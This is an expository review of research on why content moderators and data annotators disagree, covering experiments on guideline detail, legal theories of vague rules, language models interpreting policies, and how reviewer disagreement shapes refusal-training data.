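Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects how people negotiate meaning, not annotator error. The interviews support the first half of that claim, but the study can't rule out error, because the researchers gave no training and didn't ask anyone to label the same posts twice. Some posts also caused confusion by using the words in unrelated senses, such as an actual dog or British slang for cigarettes. Only 21 people took part, recruited through networks for AI researchers, and the researchers don't claim that they are representative,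 so the exact figures could easily be different in another sample. A few disagreements within a group are enough to show that membership doesn't guarantee a shared verdict, so that finding is much safer than any estimate of how common such disagreement is.

### Treating unsure raters and divided raters differently

If the sources of disagreement are distinct, a remedy for one should have little effect on the others. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Judgment Sieve*. They asked crowd workers to rate the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages by marking a range on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means that the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that the raters are confident but disagree.

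Chen and Zhang use "ambiguity" to refer to unclear comments, not unclear policies. To address it, they provided context by showing the earlier comment that the writer was replying to. To address disagreement, they had small groups of workers discuss the comments and propose guidelines to prevent similar disputes. New workers then rated all 50 comments with either the context or the guidelines.

Context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% for the tenth of comments that had left people most unsure, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth that had caused the most disagreement. Neither remedy had a statistically significant effect on the other problem. Each tenth was only five comments, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again. But scores would have become less extreme under both remedies, so this doesn't easily explain why each remedy had a clear effect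 on only one problem.

Giving context for all 50 comments increased disagreement by 3.5%, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Chen and Zhang suggest that the context may have brought out differing views of what toxicity means. Something similar could happen with the plague post. A reviewer might have left it up because she couldn't tell who "they" were. If she learned that they are the people in the shelter, she would have to decide whether the rule protects migrants. Reviewers who had agreed because they were unsure might then disagree.

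The practical benefit of sorting comments this way is less clear. In a simulation that applied each remedy only to the comments that seemed to need it, average uncertainty and average disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

### Where the sources overlap

One guideline the crowd workers wrote was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." This apparent clarification would help raters agree, but it also favors one side, because it protects harsh political speech even when the people affected by a policy find it degrading. Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a principle that asks AI systems to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who defines "equality" more precisely has to prefer some people's understanding of it to others'.

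The invented rule has this problem too. Adding either "or immigration status" or "but not immigration status" would remove the ambiguity about migrants, but choosing between them would require somebody to decide whether migrants should have protection. Rewriting the rule would therefore mean deciding whose view counts.

Some clarifications are more neutral. People with opposite views on deflection can all accept an instruction to judge only the chatbot's reply, because it specifies what to label without deciding which replies are safe. Slips and ambiguity can also overlap. If one rater in a hundred judges the wrong part of a conversation, she probably made a mistake, but if thirty do, the instructions are probably at fault.

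When reviewers are supposed to apply a rule and set their own views aside, a reviewer's values can affect her verdict only if she uses them to fill a gap in the rule or lets them override a clear rule. Rewriting the rule can close the gap, but it does not stop her from overriding a clear rule, which calls for training or supervision, as a slip does.

A platform could tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. It could show the plague post again to reviewers who had split over it, to see whether anyone had missed the photo, and then add the user's earlier posts. If they still disagreed, it could tell them to assume that the rule covers migrants, and later that it doesn't. If they agreed under both assumptions, the wording would have divided them, though their values may have influenced which reading each chose. Reviewers who removed the post under both assumptions, or left it up under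 both, might be overriding the rule or might disagree about something else in it, such as whether "plague" is dehumanising.

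## Whether more detailed guidelines reduce disagreement

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers agree more when an unclear rule is made more detailed. In one experiment, agreement (kappa) was 0.15 among people with a short definition of hate speech and 0.78 among people with full guidelines. In other studies, a definition made no consistent difference, and people who read longer rulebooks agreed less. The results differ partly because "detail" can mean several things.

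### Five kinds of detail

A platform could add detail to the invented rule on nationality and religion in at least five ways, and each would help reviewers differently with the plague post and its photo of a migrant shelter.

| Kind of detail | Possible wording | What it settles for the plague post |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A dehumanising comparison describes people as something less than human." | Very little |
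| List of inclusions and exceptions | "This includes comparisons to vermin, filth or disease. The rule protects migrants but not organisations." | "Plague" and migrants, but not who "they" are |
| Ordered questions | "First decide whom the post is about. If the text and image leave this unclear, stop and leave the post up." | What to do in case of doubt, but not how much doubt is enough |
| Worked example | "'They are vermin' above a photo of a mosque breaks the rule, because the photo identifies the target." | The verdict, for reviewers who think a shelter is like a mosque and a plague is like vermin |
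| Numerical threshold | "Treat a group as the target if at least two of these point to it: the text, the image, the user's earlier posts." | Whether the photo is enough by itself, but not whether it points to the residents |

Closing one gap in the guidelines may barely improve agreement on the verdict. The earlier illustration assumed that eight in ten reviewers would answer each of three questions in favor of a violation, so two random reviewers reached the same verdict about half the time. Suppose everyone accepts a new clause saying that the rule protects migrants. Then 64% of reviewers find a violation (0.8 × 0.8), and two random reviewers agree 54% of the time. If another clause establishes that "plague" is dehumanising, agreement rises to 68%.

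But if the first clause instead excludes migrants from protection, every reviewer will leave the post up and agreement will immediately be 100%. Excluding a group can end a disagreement by itself because it leaves reviewers none of the questions they would still have to decide if the group were included. Higher agreement does not show which rule is better, and a platform that judged its drafting by agreement alone would be tempted to protect fewer people.

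### A short definition and full guidelines

A short definition alone seems to do little to reduce disagreement. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, at the start and again above every tweet, and 31 to see no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, then rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6.

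Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.18 and 0.29, and showing people a definition of hate speech did not consistently raise it. The definition did affect what they wanted to ban. People who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, and their answers to the hate speech and ban questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. People who did not see it called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but would have banned only 17.6%.

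Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition was Twitter's rule about what users "may not" post, so anyone who thought a tweet met it had just read that Twitter bans such tweets. Saying that the tweet should not be banned would have meant objecting to the rule.

The definition also left open the questions that these tweets raised. It listed national origin and religion among the protected characteristics, but not refugee or immigration status, and it prohibited "directly" attacking people without explaining what counts as an attack. Someone applying it to one of the researchers' own examples, "the refugees will live off our money", still has to decide whether the sentence is an attack and whether refugees are a protected group. The researchers knew several published definitions, yet had reached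 an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets themselves. Twenty tweets are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the definition, but a large one seems unlikely.

Röttger and colleagues compared a short definition of hate speech with detailed guidelines. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. They deliberately chose difficult tweets, each of which had split its three original annotators two to one. The first group gave their personal views. The second received a two-part definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. The third received the detailed guidelines.

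| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of the tweets in the first two groups, but on only about 6% in the third. Prevalence doesn't explain the third group's higher kappa, because the figures imply that the less common verdict made up a similar share of all verdicts in each group, about 20% in the first two and 17% in the third. People with the short definition also tended to disagree about the same tweets as people giving their personal views, which suggests that they filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions.

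This is the strongest evidence that detail can help, because the researchers assigned people at random and gave them all the same material. But according to the prompts in the paper's appendix, only the group with full guidelines was also told to disregard personal feelings about a post. That one sentence may have contributed to the three-quarters drop in disagreement, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often these annotators applied the guidelines correctly.

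### Facebook's standards and personal opinion

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, found a smaller benefit using a real platform's rules. They collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. Ten Arab crowd workers judged each post without knowing it came from Facebook. The workers were drawn from a pool of 106 who had scored at least 80% on control posts with clear answers. They checked each post against translated summaries of Facebook's standards, which covered 24 kinds of violation, and then said whether they personally thought it should come down.

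Fleiss' kappa was 0.522 when workers applied the standards and 0.366 when they gave their personal opinion, but more than half of this difference comes from how common each verdict was. Workers found a violation in 40.6% of judgments and personally favored removal in 28.8%. These figures imply that two workers gave the same verdict about 77% of the time under the standards and 74% of the time on personal opinion. If the opinion verdicts had been split as evenly as those under the standards, 74% agreement would have produced a kappa of about 0.46.

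The counts for individual posts are similarly mixed. All ten workers agreed on 169 posts under the standards, barely more than the 161 when giving their opinions. But the number of posts that divided workers roughly evenly, with four to six votes for removal, fell from 98 to 65 under the standards. The standards apparently helped most with these closely divided posts.

The comparison may also understate the effect of the written standards, because the same people answered both questions in one sitting, always starting with the one about the standards. Someone who had just found that a post broke a rule might be more inclined to want it removed, which would make the two sets of answers more alike.

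The workers disagreed with Facebook more than with each other about posts supporting Palestinian armed groups. Facebook had removed these posts, but most workers considered them acceptable. The summary they read prohibited support for groups "engaged in terrorist activity" but didn't name any. A list of banned organisations would have settled many of these cases, at least for workers willing to apply it.

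### Longer rules and ordinary readers

People may even disagree more when the rules are longer. Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, asked people in a laboratory to judge whether posts broke the rules of ten platforms. Participants' interpretations differed from one another, especially for platforms with longer documents. An early account of this work, ZeMKI's *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?* (2024), describes a sample of 337 people whose browsing the researchers tracked. In the preliminary results, guidelines that were longer and required more clicks took more time to use and produced less consistent answers.

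This doesn't show that length caused the disagreement, because long guidelines differ from short ones in other ways. Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025) measured 89 sets of community guidelines in *Written for Lawyers or Users?* and found that the largest platforms tended to have the longest guidelines and the most complex in meaning. People who struggled with a long document may have struggled because its rules were complicated.

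A second experiment by Quint and colleagues helps separate the effect of length from that of complexity. They shortened Meta's guidelines without simplifying the rules, and disagreement about what Meta moderates did not fall. That makes sense if the difficulty lies in the distinctions readers have to draw, because a rule that treats nationality, immigration status and political affiliation in three different ways still does so at half the length. The researchers recommend clearer guidance built around examples. This is plausible, but the experiment varied length, so it doesn't show whether examples would work better.

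### Revising guidelines between rounds

A team can have people label some items, find out where they disagree, and revise the guidelines before the next round, rather than writing all the detail in advance. The added detail then addresses actual disputes. Most reports make it hard to tell how much the revision helped, because other things also change between rounds.

In *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, 2018), four annotators sorted about 500 social media posts into overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49. They also had to choose one type of aggression for each aggressive post, such as a physical threat or an attack on someone's caste. Many posts fitted several types, and the guidelines left most of the types undefined. The researchers therefore defined the categories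 more rigorously and let annotators choose more than one type.

In the second round, agreement on the three main categories was "slightly above 72%". Kumar and colleagues describe this as significantly higher than before, but the earlier figure was an alpha of 0.49, which is on a different scale, so agreement may have risen or fallen. If the 72% is ordinary percentage agreement, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58 with three equally common categories, or about 0.40 with one category accounting for 70% of verdicts and the other two for 15% each.

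The second round also used different posts and people: about 1,100 posts and 77 crowd workers, some of whom labelled only ten posts. The task changed too, because annotators could assign several types to a post and no longer had to guess which of two correct answers a colleague would pick. That change may be sensible, but any agreement it added isn't evidence that people understood the definitions better.

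To test a revision of the guidelines fairly, researchers would randomly assign new reviewers to the old or the new version, give both groups posts that weren't used to write the revision, and report the same measure of disagreement for each group. Testing on the posts that prompted the changes would show only that reviewers can look up the answers in the new version.

### Breaking the verdict into parts

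Another approach replaces one broad question with several narrower ones. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, propose five choices that anyone defining hate speech should make:

- Which groups does the rule protect?
- Does it also protect socially dominant groups?
- Does it matter who the speaker is?
- What has to connect the attack to the group, such as a slur or a stereotype?
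- Which possible consequences count, from insult to incitement of violence?

They illustrate the fourth choice with "They should lock you up!", which is hostile but counts as hate speech under their approach only if something in the text, such as a slur, ties it to the target's group. If reviewers applied the same test to the plague post, they would have to decide whether a photo of a shelter is enough of a connection.

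Khurana and colleagues reviewed 20 English-language datasets and found none with a definition that took the speaker into account. This matters for reclaimed slurs, where annotators' verdicts varied with what they assumed about the speaker. Khurana and colleagues did not test whether their criteria improve agreement, but they argue that a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases. They also argue that even researchers who want a range of opinions should decide which part of the question to leave open.

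Reviewers need different questions to judge harassment. *Backlash or Bullying?* distinguishes bullying from legitimate disapproval by intensity, specificity and persistence. It reports that this framework gave moderators clear and consistent guidance on real discussions from the platform Patio. Persistence is useful to include because a comment that looks harmless on its own may be the twentieth from the same person.

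Hou goes further and adds a points system. Annotators first decide whether a tweet is directed at another person or group. They then give one point for each aggressive item, such as a slur or an insult, and half a point for anything that intensifies aggression, such as irony or a rhetorical question. A tweet is toxic only if it is directed at someone else and at least mildly aggressive. A tweet in which someone swears at their own mistake scores a point for aggression but isn't toxic, because it isn't directed at anyone else.

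The two annotators described earlier, whose kappa for toxicity was 0.75, used these criteria. Another two, who judged whether the same 400 tweets were toxic or offensive without the criteria, had a kappa of 0.52 and disagreed on 94 tweets, compared with 30 for the first pair. But Hou chose the second pair, a marketing student and a linguistics student, to resemble a varied crowd of workers. The first pair were both linguistics students trained in the criteria, and their shared background may have contributed as much to their higher agreement as the points system did.

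The criteria also gave annotators a different idea of toxicity, which they applied consistently. Hou found that annotators with criteria agreed with those without them on only 66% to 76% of tweets, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.40. The change is fine if the project wants toxicity judged this way, but the results may surprise users.

A threshold can also look more precise than it is. The paper's main text assigns levels of aggression to scores of 0, 1 and above 1, but not to 0.5, the score of a tweet whose only relevant feature is a rhetorical question. Two annotators who disagree about whether a remark is ironic will also calculate different scores.

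### Making reviewers cite a clause

Detailed guidelines can't help if reviewers don't consult them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tested a method that forces annotators to consult them. The task was to decide whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. One pair of annotators labelled 200 sentences in the usual way. Another pair only cited the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted the citations into verdicts.

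| Krippendorff's alpha | First 100 sentences | Second 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, ordinary labelling | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Verdict, citing guidelines | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Choice of guideline | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Citing guidelines did not improve agreement on the verdict, and it took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences instead of 60. The small differences between the first two rows mean little because agreement was measured between only two people at a time.

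The method is more useful for showing the reasons behind an agreed verdict. The annotators who cited guidelines chose at least partly different ones for 115 sentences, but their verdicts still matched on 66 of them. Those 66 make up 44% of the 151 sentences on which they gave the same verdict. Ordinary labels would not have shown this, just as they would not show that two reviewers left the plague post up for different reasons.

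The annotators who labelled in the usual way said they came to rely more on their own criteria and looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need them, or stopped following them closely, and it is impossible to tell which from their labels. The same is probably true of moderators who work from memory. Asking them to cite a clause for every post would take a lot of time, but doing it for a small sample would reveal which clauses they confuse.

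### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Less detail | More detail | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: no definition or Twitter's definition | Alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 | Same range | Different people, assigned at random |
| Röttger and colleagues: short definition or full guidelines | Kappa 0.15 | Kappa 0.78 | An instruction to disregard feelings |
| Magdy and colleagues: personal opinion or Facebook's standards | Kappa 0.366 | Kappa 0.522 | The question and the prevalence of each verdict |
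| Kumar and colleagues: before or after revision | Alpha 0.49 | Agreement just above 72% | The people, the posts, the task and the measure |
| Hou: no criteria or a points system | Kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.75 | The people and their training |

Röttger and colleagues gave crowd workers one set of criteria for one kind of violation, while participants in the laboratory study by Quint and colleagues had to find their way around ten whole rulebooks. Moderators also have to know a whole rulebook, but they study it for weeks and apply it every day. None of these experiments tested working moderators with more and less detailed versions of their own policy, so they can't show whether training makes long rules manageable.

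The fit between the rules and the sample may matter even more. Röttger and colleagues used tweets from the same 2017 collection as Hou. Khurana and colleagues point out that the collection's definition of hate speech didn't specify which groups could be targets. The collection is also full of slang and casual swearing. If people had disagreed about a tweet because they hadn't been told whether an insult without a protected target counts, a guideline that answers this would settle that tweet and every similar one. Two of the most encouraging results may therefore come from tweets with unusually many disagreements that a written rule could resolve.

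Twitter's definition did not have this advantage with the refugee tweets. It did not cover the status of refugees and was vague about attacks, and judging many of the tweets presumably depended on one or both. Facebook's standards fell somewhere in between. They were fairly clear about insults against religious or national groups, but less helpful to workers judging praise for an armed group that the standards didn't name.

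A longer policy will reduce disagreement about a post only if the added text settles the question that divides reviewers, and if they find and remember it. More pages on weapons sales would not help reviewers agree on the plague post. Stating whether immigration status counts might help a great deal, but only if reviewers already agree on how to read "they" and "plague".

### Does training hide useful disagreement?

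Some researchers object that training and detailed rules increase agreement by suppressing differences worth knowing about. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) had 170 people evaluate one hateful and one neutral post on many points, such as whether the post encouraged violence or degraded people. Judgments varied with age and personality, and Sang and Stanton argue that projects lose valuable information when they discard minority labels. One hateful post is limited evidence about the effects of age or personality, but the objection doesn't depend on those results.

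Earlier research cited by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black annotators were more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic. If a platform trained both groups to apply the non-Black annotators' standard, agreement would improve, but the evidence of a problem would disappear. Hou similarly concedes that the points system may miss meanings that linguists and social scientists haven't yet recognised.

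The usual reply is that a platform has to apply one rule, so that two users who post the same sentence get the same result, whatever the age or personality of the moderator who sees it. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it. People can't challenge a moderator's private sense of what is hateful in the same way.

This reply is convincing about verdicts. When moderators each follow their own conscience, the outcome depends on who is on shift, and minority views gain no more influence over the policy. But the need for a single rule doesn't determine what the rule should be, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one standard can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. The objection is therefore a good reason to collect people's own opinions before writing or revising a rule,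 but not to leave the rule vague.

A platform could ask moderators both whether a post violates a rule and whether they personally favor removing it, as Magdy and colleagues asked their workers. Those workers found violations more often than they favored removal, so at least some of them could apply a rule without endorsing it. But moderators' answers may not reliably show what people think of a policy. In the refugee survey, people who were shown Twitter's rule almost never wanted to ban a tweet that the rule allowed, or to keep one that it prohibited. It would be safer to ask people who haven't read the rule.

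## Why some ambiguity survives any written rule

If one clause can settle a question that divides reviewers, a platform might hope to keep adding clauses until no such questions remain. An argument from the philosophy of law implies that this can't work. Applied to content policies, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A written rule has to use general words, because its authors can't list every future post.
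2. General words have clear cases and borderline cases.
3. A clause that clarifies a borderline case uses more general words, which have borderline cases of their own.
4. People keep posting things that the authors didn't foresee.
5. Therefore, some posts will always divide careful readers of the rule.

### Vehicles in the park

The argument comes mainly from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it's less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases" around it. Without the core, he argued, people couldn't communicate rules. Cases in the penumbra share some features with the standard case and lack others. For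 the phrase "dehumanising comparison", "They are vermin" is in the core, while "They are a plague on this town" is probably in the penumbra.

A law has to use general words for classes of people, acts and things because it must guide many people without giving each of them separate directions, as Hart explains in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He called the resulting uncertainty "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant something like the possibility of vagueness. A word that is clear today can become unclear when something new appears, as "vehicle" might with the first electric scooter.

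Hart argued that logical deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule's wording applies, and that "someone must take the responsibility" of deciding it. The decision can still be rational, but judging it better than the alternatives seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be. This is awkward for a platform that asks moderators to set their own views aside. When the wording doesn't settle a case, a reviewer has to consider what the rule is for, and two careful reviewers can disagree about that without either making a mistake.

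The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that wording alone could settle even a rule's core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he replied to Hart with the example of a working truck that serves as a war memorial in the park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that people would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the park rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. Similarly, when a user quotes "They are vermin" to condemn it, the words are in the core of the content rule, but removing the post would defeat that rule's purpose.

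Fuller's example shows that a clear word can give a bad or doubtful result in an unusual setting. Wording can still settle some cases, since the rule clearly stops people from driving a car across the grass. A drafter can also add an exception for memorials, or for quotations that condemn what they quote, once someone has thought of it.

### Clauses made of more words

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of Facebook's hate speech policy from about 50 words in 2011 to 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Meta then cut it to roughly 1,300. The Cato Institute attributes the growth of platform policies partly to attempts to make moderation more consistent. It also points out that companies can't always predict how people will use their platforms, especially during events such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

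Some of Facebook's added clauses illustrate the third. The policy now bans comparisons with animals in general or with types of animal that are "culturally perceived as inferior", and lists examples "including but not limited to" apes, rats, pigs and worms when used against particular groups. Reviewers can decide many posts from these examples, but one who sees a group compared to pigeons may have to decide whether people regard pigeons as inferior, and in whose culture.

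An exception can also create new questions. Meta allows users to repeat a slur in order to condemn it, or to use it in an empowering way, if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove" the post. Two reviewers who know this clause by heart can disagree about whether a user's intention is clear, and if they agree that it isn't, they can still disagree about whether to remove the post.

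### Rules, standards and the plague post

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrower sense when they contrast rules with standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically take more effort to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them afterwards.

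A platform that makes many decisions has good reason to prefer precise rules to vague standards. If a rule takes 500 hours longer to write than a standard but saves two seconds per verdict, it makes up the extra writing time after 900,000 verdicts. At the rate moderators on the Polish site Wykop judge reported items, that would take three to six months if every report involved the rule.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines a rule as having its content settled before people act, and a standard as having it settled afterwards. He treats the amount of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude and a standard can list many factors to weigh. Crude rules are especially likely to give the wrong result because they ignore features of a case that their drafters didn't foresee or chose to leave out.

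The invented post shows the trade-off if we suppose that one platform removes every post containing "plague", "vermin" or "cockroach", and another removes every post that "dehumanises" people.

| Post | Banned-word rule | "Dehumanises" standard |
|---|---|---|
| "They are a plague on this town", above a photo of a migrant shelter | Remove | Reviewers divide |
| "They are a p1ague on this town", above the same photo | Leave up | Reviewers divide |
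| "Someone call pest control", above the same photo | Leave up, which is probably a mistake | Most reviewers would probably remove it |
| "The plague reached London in 1665" | Remove, which is a mistake | Leave up |

The banned-word rule took more work to write, since someone had to choose the words, but software can apply it instantly and always get the same result. The rule also treats the first two posts differently because of one character, and it removes a history lesson. Keydar and colleagues describe both kinds of error in real word lists. Users evade the lists with creative misspellings, and a slur for transgender people is also a legitimate technical term in discussions of cars.

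The platform could fix its rule by adding spellings and an exception for posts about disease. But then someone would have to decide whether a post is "about disease", and the first author could claim that his was. The standard avoids these mistakes, but it leaves the disputed posts to whoever happens to review them.

### How much ambiguity has to remain

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that some ambiguity will remain. It could affect a large share of a platform's posts or one post in a million. Hart himself thought that the American legal "Realists" somewhat exaggerated how much freedom judges have.

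The third premise is true of most clarifying clauses, but it doesn't establish how many posts fall into the new penumbra. "The rule protects migrants" leaves doubt about whether it covers foreign students or citizens whose parents immigrated, but far fewer posts will depend on those questions than on whether migrants have any protection. The fourth premise matters only when a new post differs from earlier ones in a way that affects the verdict, and many new posts presumably repeat old insults about different people.

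Ambiguity shrinks only when revisions to a policy settle disputes faster than new ones appear. Suppose reviewers disagree about 10% of posts, and each revision settles half of the disputes, but its wording creates one new dispute for every ten that existed before. If no new kinds of post appear, each revision cuts the disputed share by 40%, to 6%, then 3.6%, then about 2.2%. If new kinds of post add half a percentage point between revisions, the share levels off at 1.25% before each revision. If they add four points, it returns to 10% before each revision, however many times the platform revises its policy.

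Nobody seems to have measured these rates on a real platform, but Röttger and colleagues' experiment with full guidelines suggests that much disagreement can be avoided. The disagreement that remained in their experiment probably came from mistakes as well as ambiguity.

A platform can also avoid the second premise by choosing a sharp line. Software that checks for an exact sequence of characters has no borderline cases once its engineers have decided how to handle capital letters and text inside images. A rule to leave everything up has none either. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every possible rule, but it does apply to rules that depend on what a post means, and a platform without such rules will get many verdicts wrong.

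Reviewers may all resolve a borderline case the same way, either out of habit or because someone with authority has already decided a similar case. This can make verdicts much more consistent without making the policy any clearer to users. But precedents have borderline cases too, because reviewers have to decide whether a new post is similar enough to the earlier one.

### "Rules by the millions"

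Language models might seem to get around the first premise, because they don't depend only on clauses that people can write down. Keydar and colleagues argue that a model learns an immense number of patterns of language and context in training, each of which works like a tiny rule. The model combines many of these patterns when it judges a post, so its verdicts can respond to context as a standard would, although it reaches them by mechanical calculation. Keydar and colleagues call this "rules by the millions".

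In a small test, Google's Gemini received a one-sentence definition of hate speech and the claim that nearly every major television channel and advertising medium in the United States is Jewish-owned. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it was unattributed and when the prompt attributed it to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, but not when the prompt attributed it to the *New York Times*.

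Keydar and colleagues conclude that the model responds reliably to relevant context and ignores irrelevant details. Three prompts can't establish this, especially since none varied an irrelevant detail. It's also debatable whether the newspaper's name should have changed the verdict, because an antisemitic claim may do more harm when readers think a respected source made it. The definition didn't settle that question, and a model with different training might have given the opposite answer to Gemini's.

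A model can use millions of learned patterns to reach a verdict on every post, but this doesn't make the written rule less ambiguous. Keydar and colleagues worry that nobody can tell which patterns decided a case, and that the model's written explanation only makes the decision seem transparent. They also warn that training a model to apply the policy more literally might make it worse at using context, and its use of context is the main reason to prefer it to a word list.

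### Finding and rewriting ambiguous rules

A more modest use of language models is to find the rules that cause disagreement and suggest better wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 56 rules for chatbots, adapted from principles that the AI developer Anthropic published for its model Claude. Five language models judged whether real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, on universal equality and "humanity's benefit", there was disagreement on more than 85% of the conversations.

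He and colleagues then borrowed two remedies from law. The first was to tell the models how to read a rule, using 12 strategies based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose, a contrast close to the one that divided Hart and Fuller. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the models, giving all of them the same strategy usually made their verdicts more consistent. The benefit varied by rule, and only a few strategies helped with "humanity's benefit".

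The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues gave one model each of the 12 strategies in turn, to simulate 12 interpreters. They measured disagreement on each conversation by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. Entropy is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. If one of 12 interpreters disagrees with the other 11, entropy is 0.41.

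He and colleagues chose the five rules with the highest average entropy. In one version of the method, a smaller model proposed ten rewrites of a rule, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement, then repeated the process. In another, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for reducing disagreement and staying close to the original wording. They tested the rewrites on 5,000 conversations they hadn't used to develop them.

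| Original rule for the chatbot's reply, shortened | Best rewrite, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
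| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, between 72% and 95%, but much of the improvement may come from conversations that had little to do with the rule. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a soup recipe. A literal reader could say the reply fails to "discourage and oppose torture", while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would see no problem. Under the rewritten rule, both would agree that the recipe complies. That correction is useful, but it doesn't show that the interpreters would agree about a difficult conversation on torture.

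The first three rewrites also turn a duty into a prohibition. A neutral answer to a user who praises slavery might break the original rule but comply with the new one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these rewrites, most found no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that the rule still works as intended. Someone who knows what the rule was meant to do would have to approve each rewrite.

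The 12 interpreters were the same model with different instructions, so people or other models might still disagree about the new wording. Although He and colleagues set out to find the rule whose most divisive case causes the least disagreement, their experiments minimised average disagreement. The rewritten rule on torture has an average entropy of 0.027, which could mean that the interpreters agreed on 4,865 conversations and split evenly on the other 135.

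## How disagreement enters the data that teaches models to refuse

To teach a chatbot to decline certain requests, a developer collects human judgments about requests and answers, then trains the model to give replies that fit them. Some developers also train models to follow a written specification. Rewriting a rule can change how reviewers decide later, but it doesn't change the verdicts already collected. When reviewers disagree, the developer must decide how to turn their conflicting verdicts into a training signal, and that choice can affect how often the model refuses.

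Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How many of these sleeping pills is too many?" One reviewer sees a careful patient, and another sees someone who may be planning an overdose. Their verdicts can enter training in three forms:

- Example answers: a reviewer writes or approves a reply, such as the maximum dose or a refusal, and the model learns to imitate it.
- Preferences: a reviewer picks the better or safer of two replies. A separate reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well.
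- Safe or unsafe labels: a reviewer labels a question together with its answer. These labels can train a filter that blocks unsafe replies, or a cost model that penalises the chatbot for them during training.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used dataset that contains both preferences and labels. More than 70 crowdworkers checked question-answer pairs against 14 kinds of harm, including self-harm and drug abuse. Workers then ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness. They had to rank every answer labelled safe above every answer labelled unsafe, so a disputed label could also affect the ranking.

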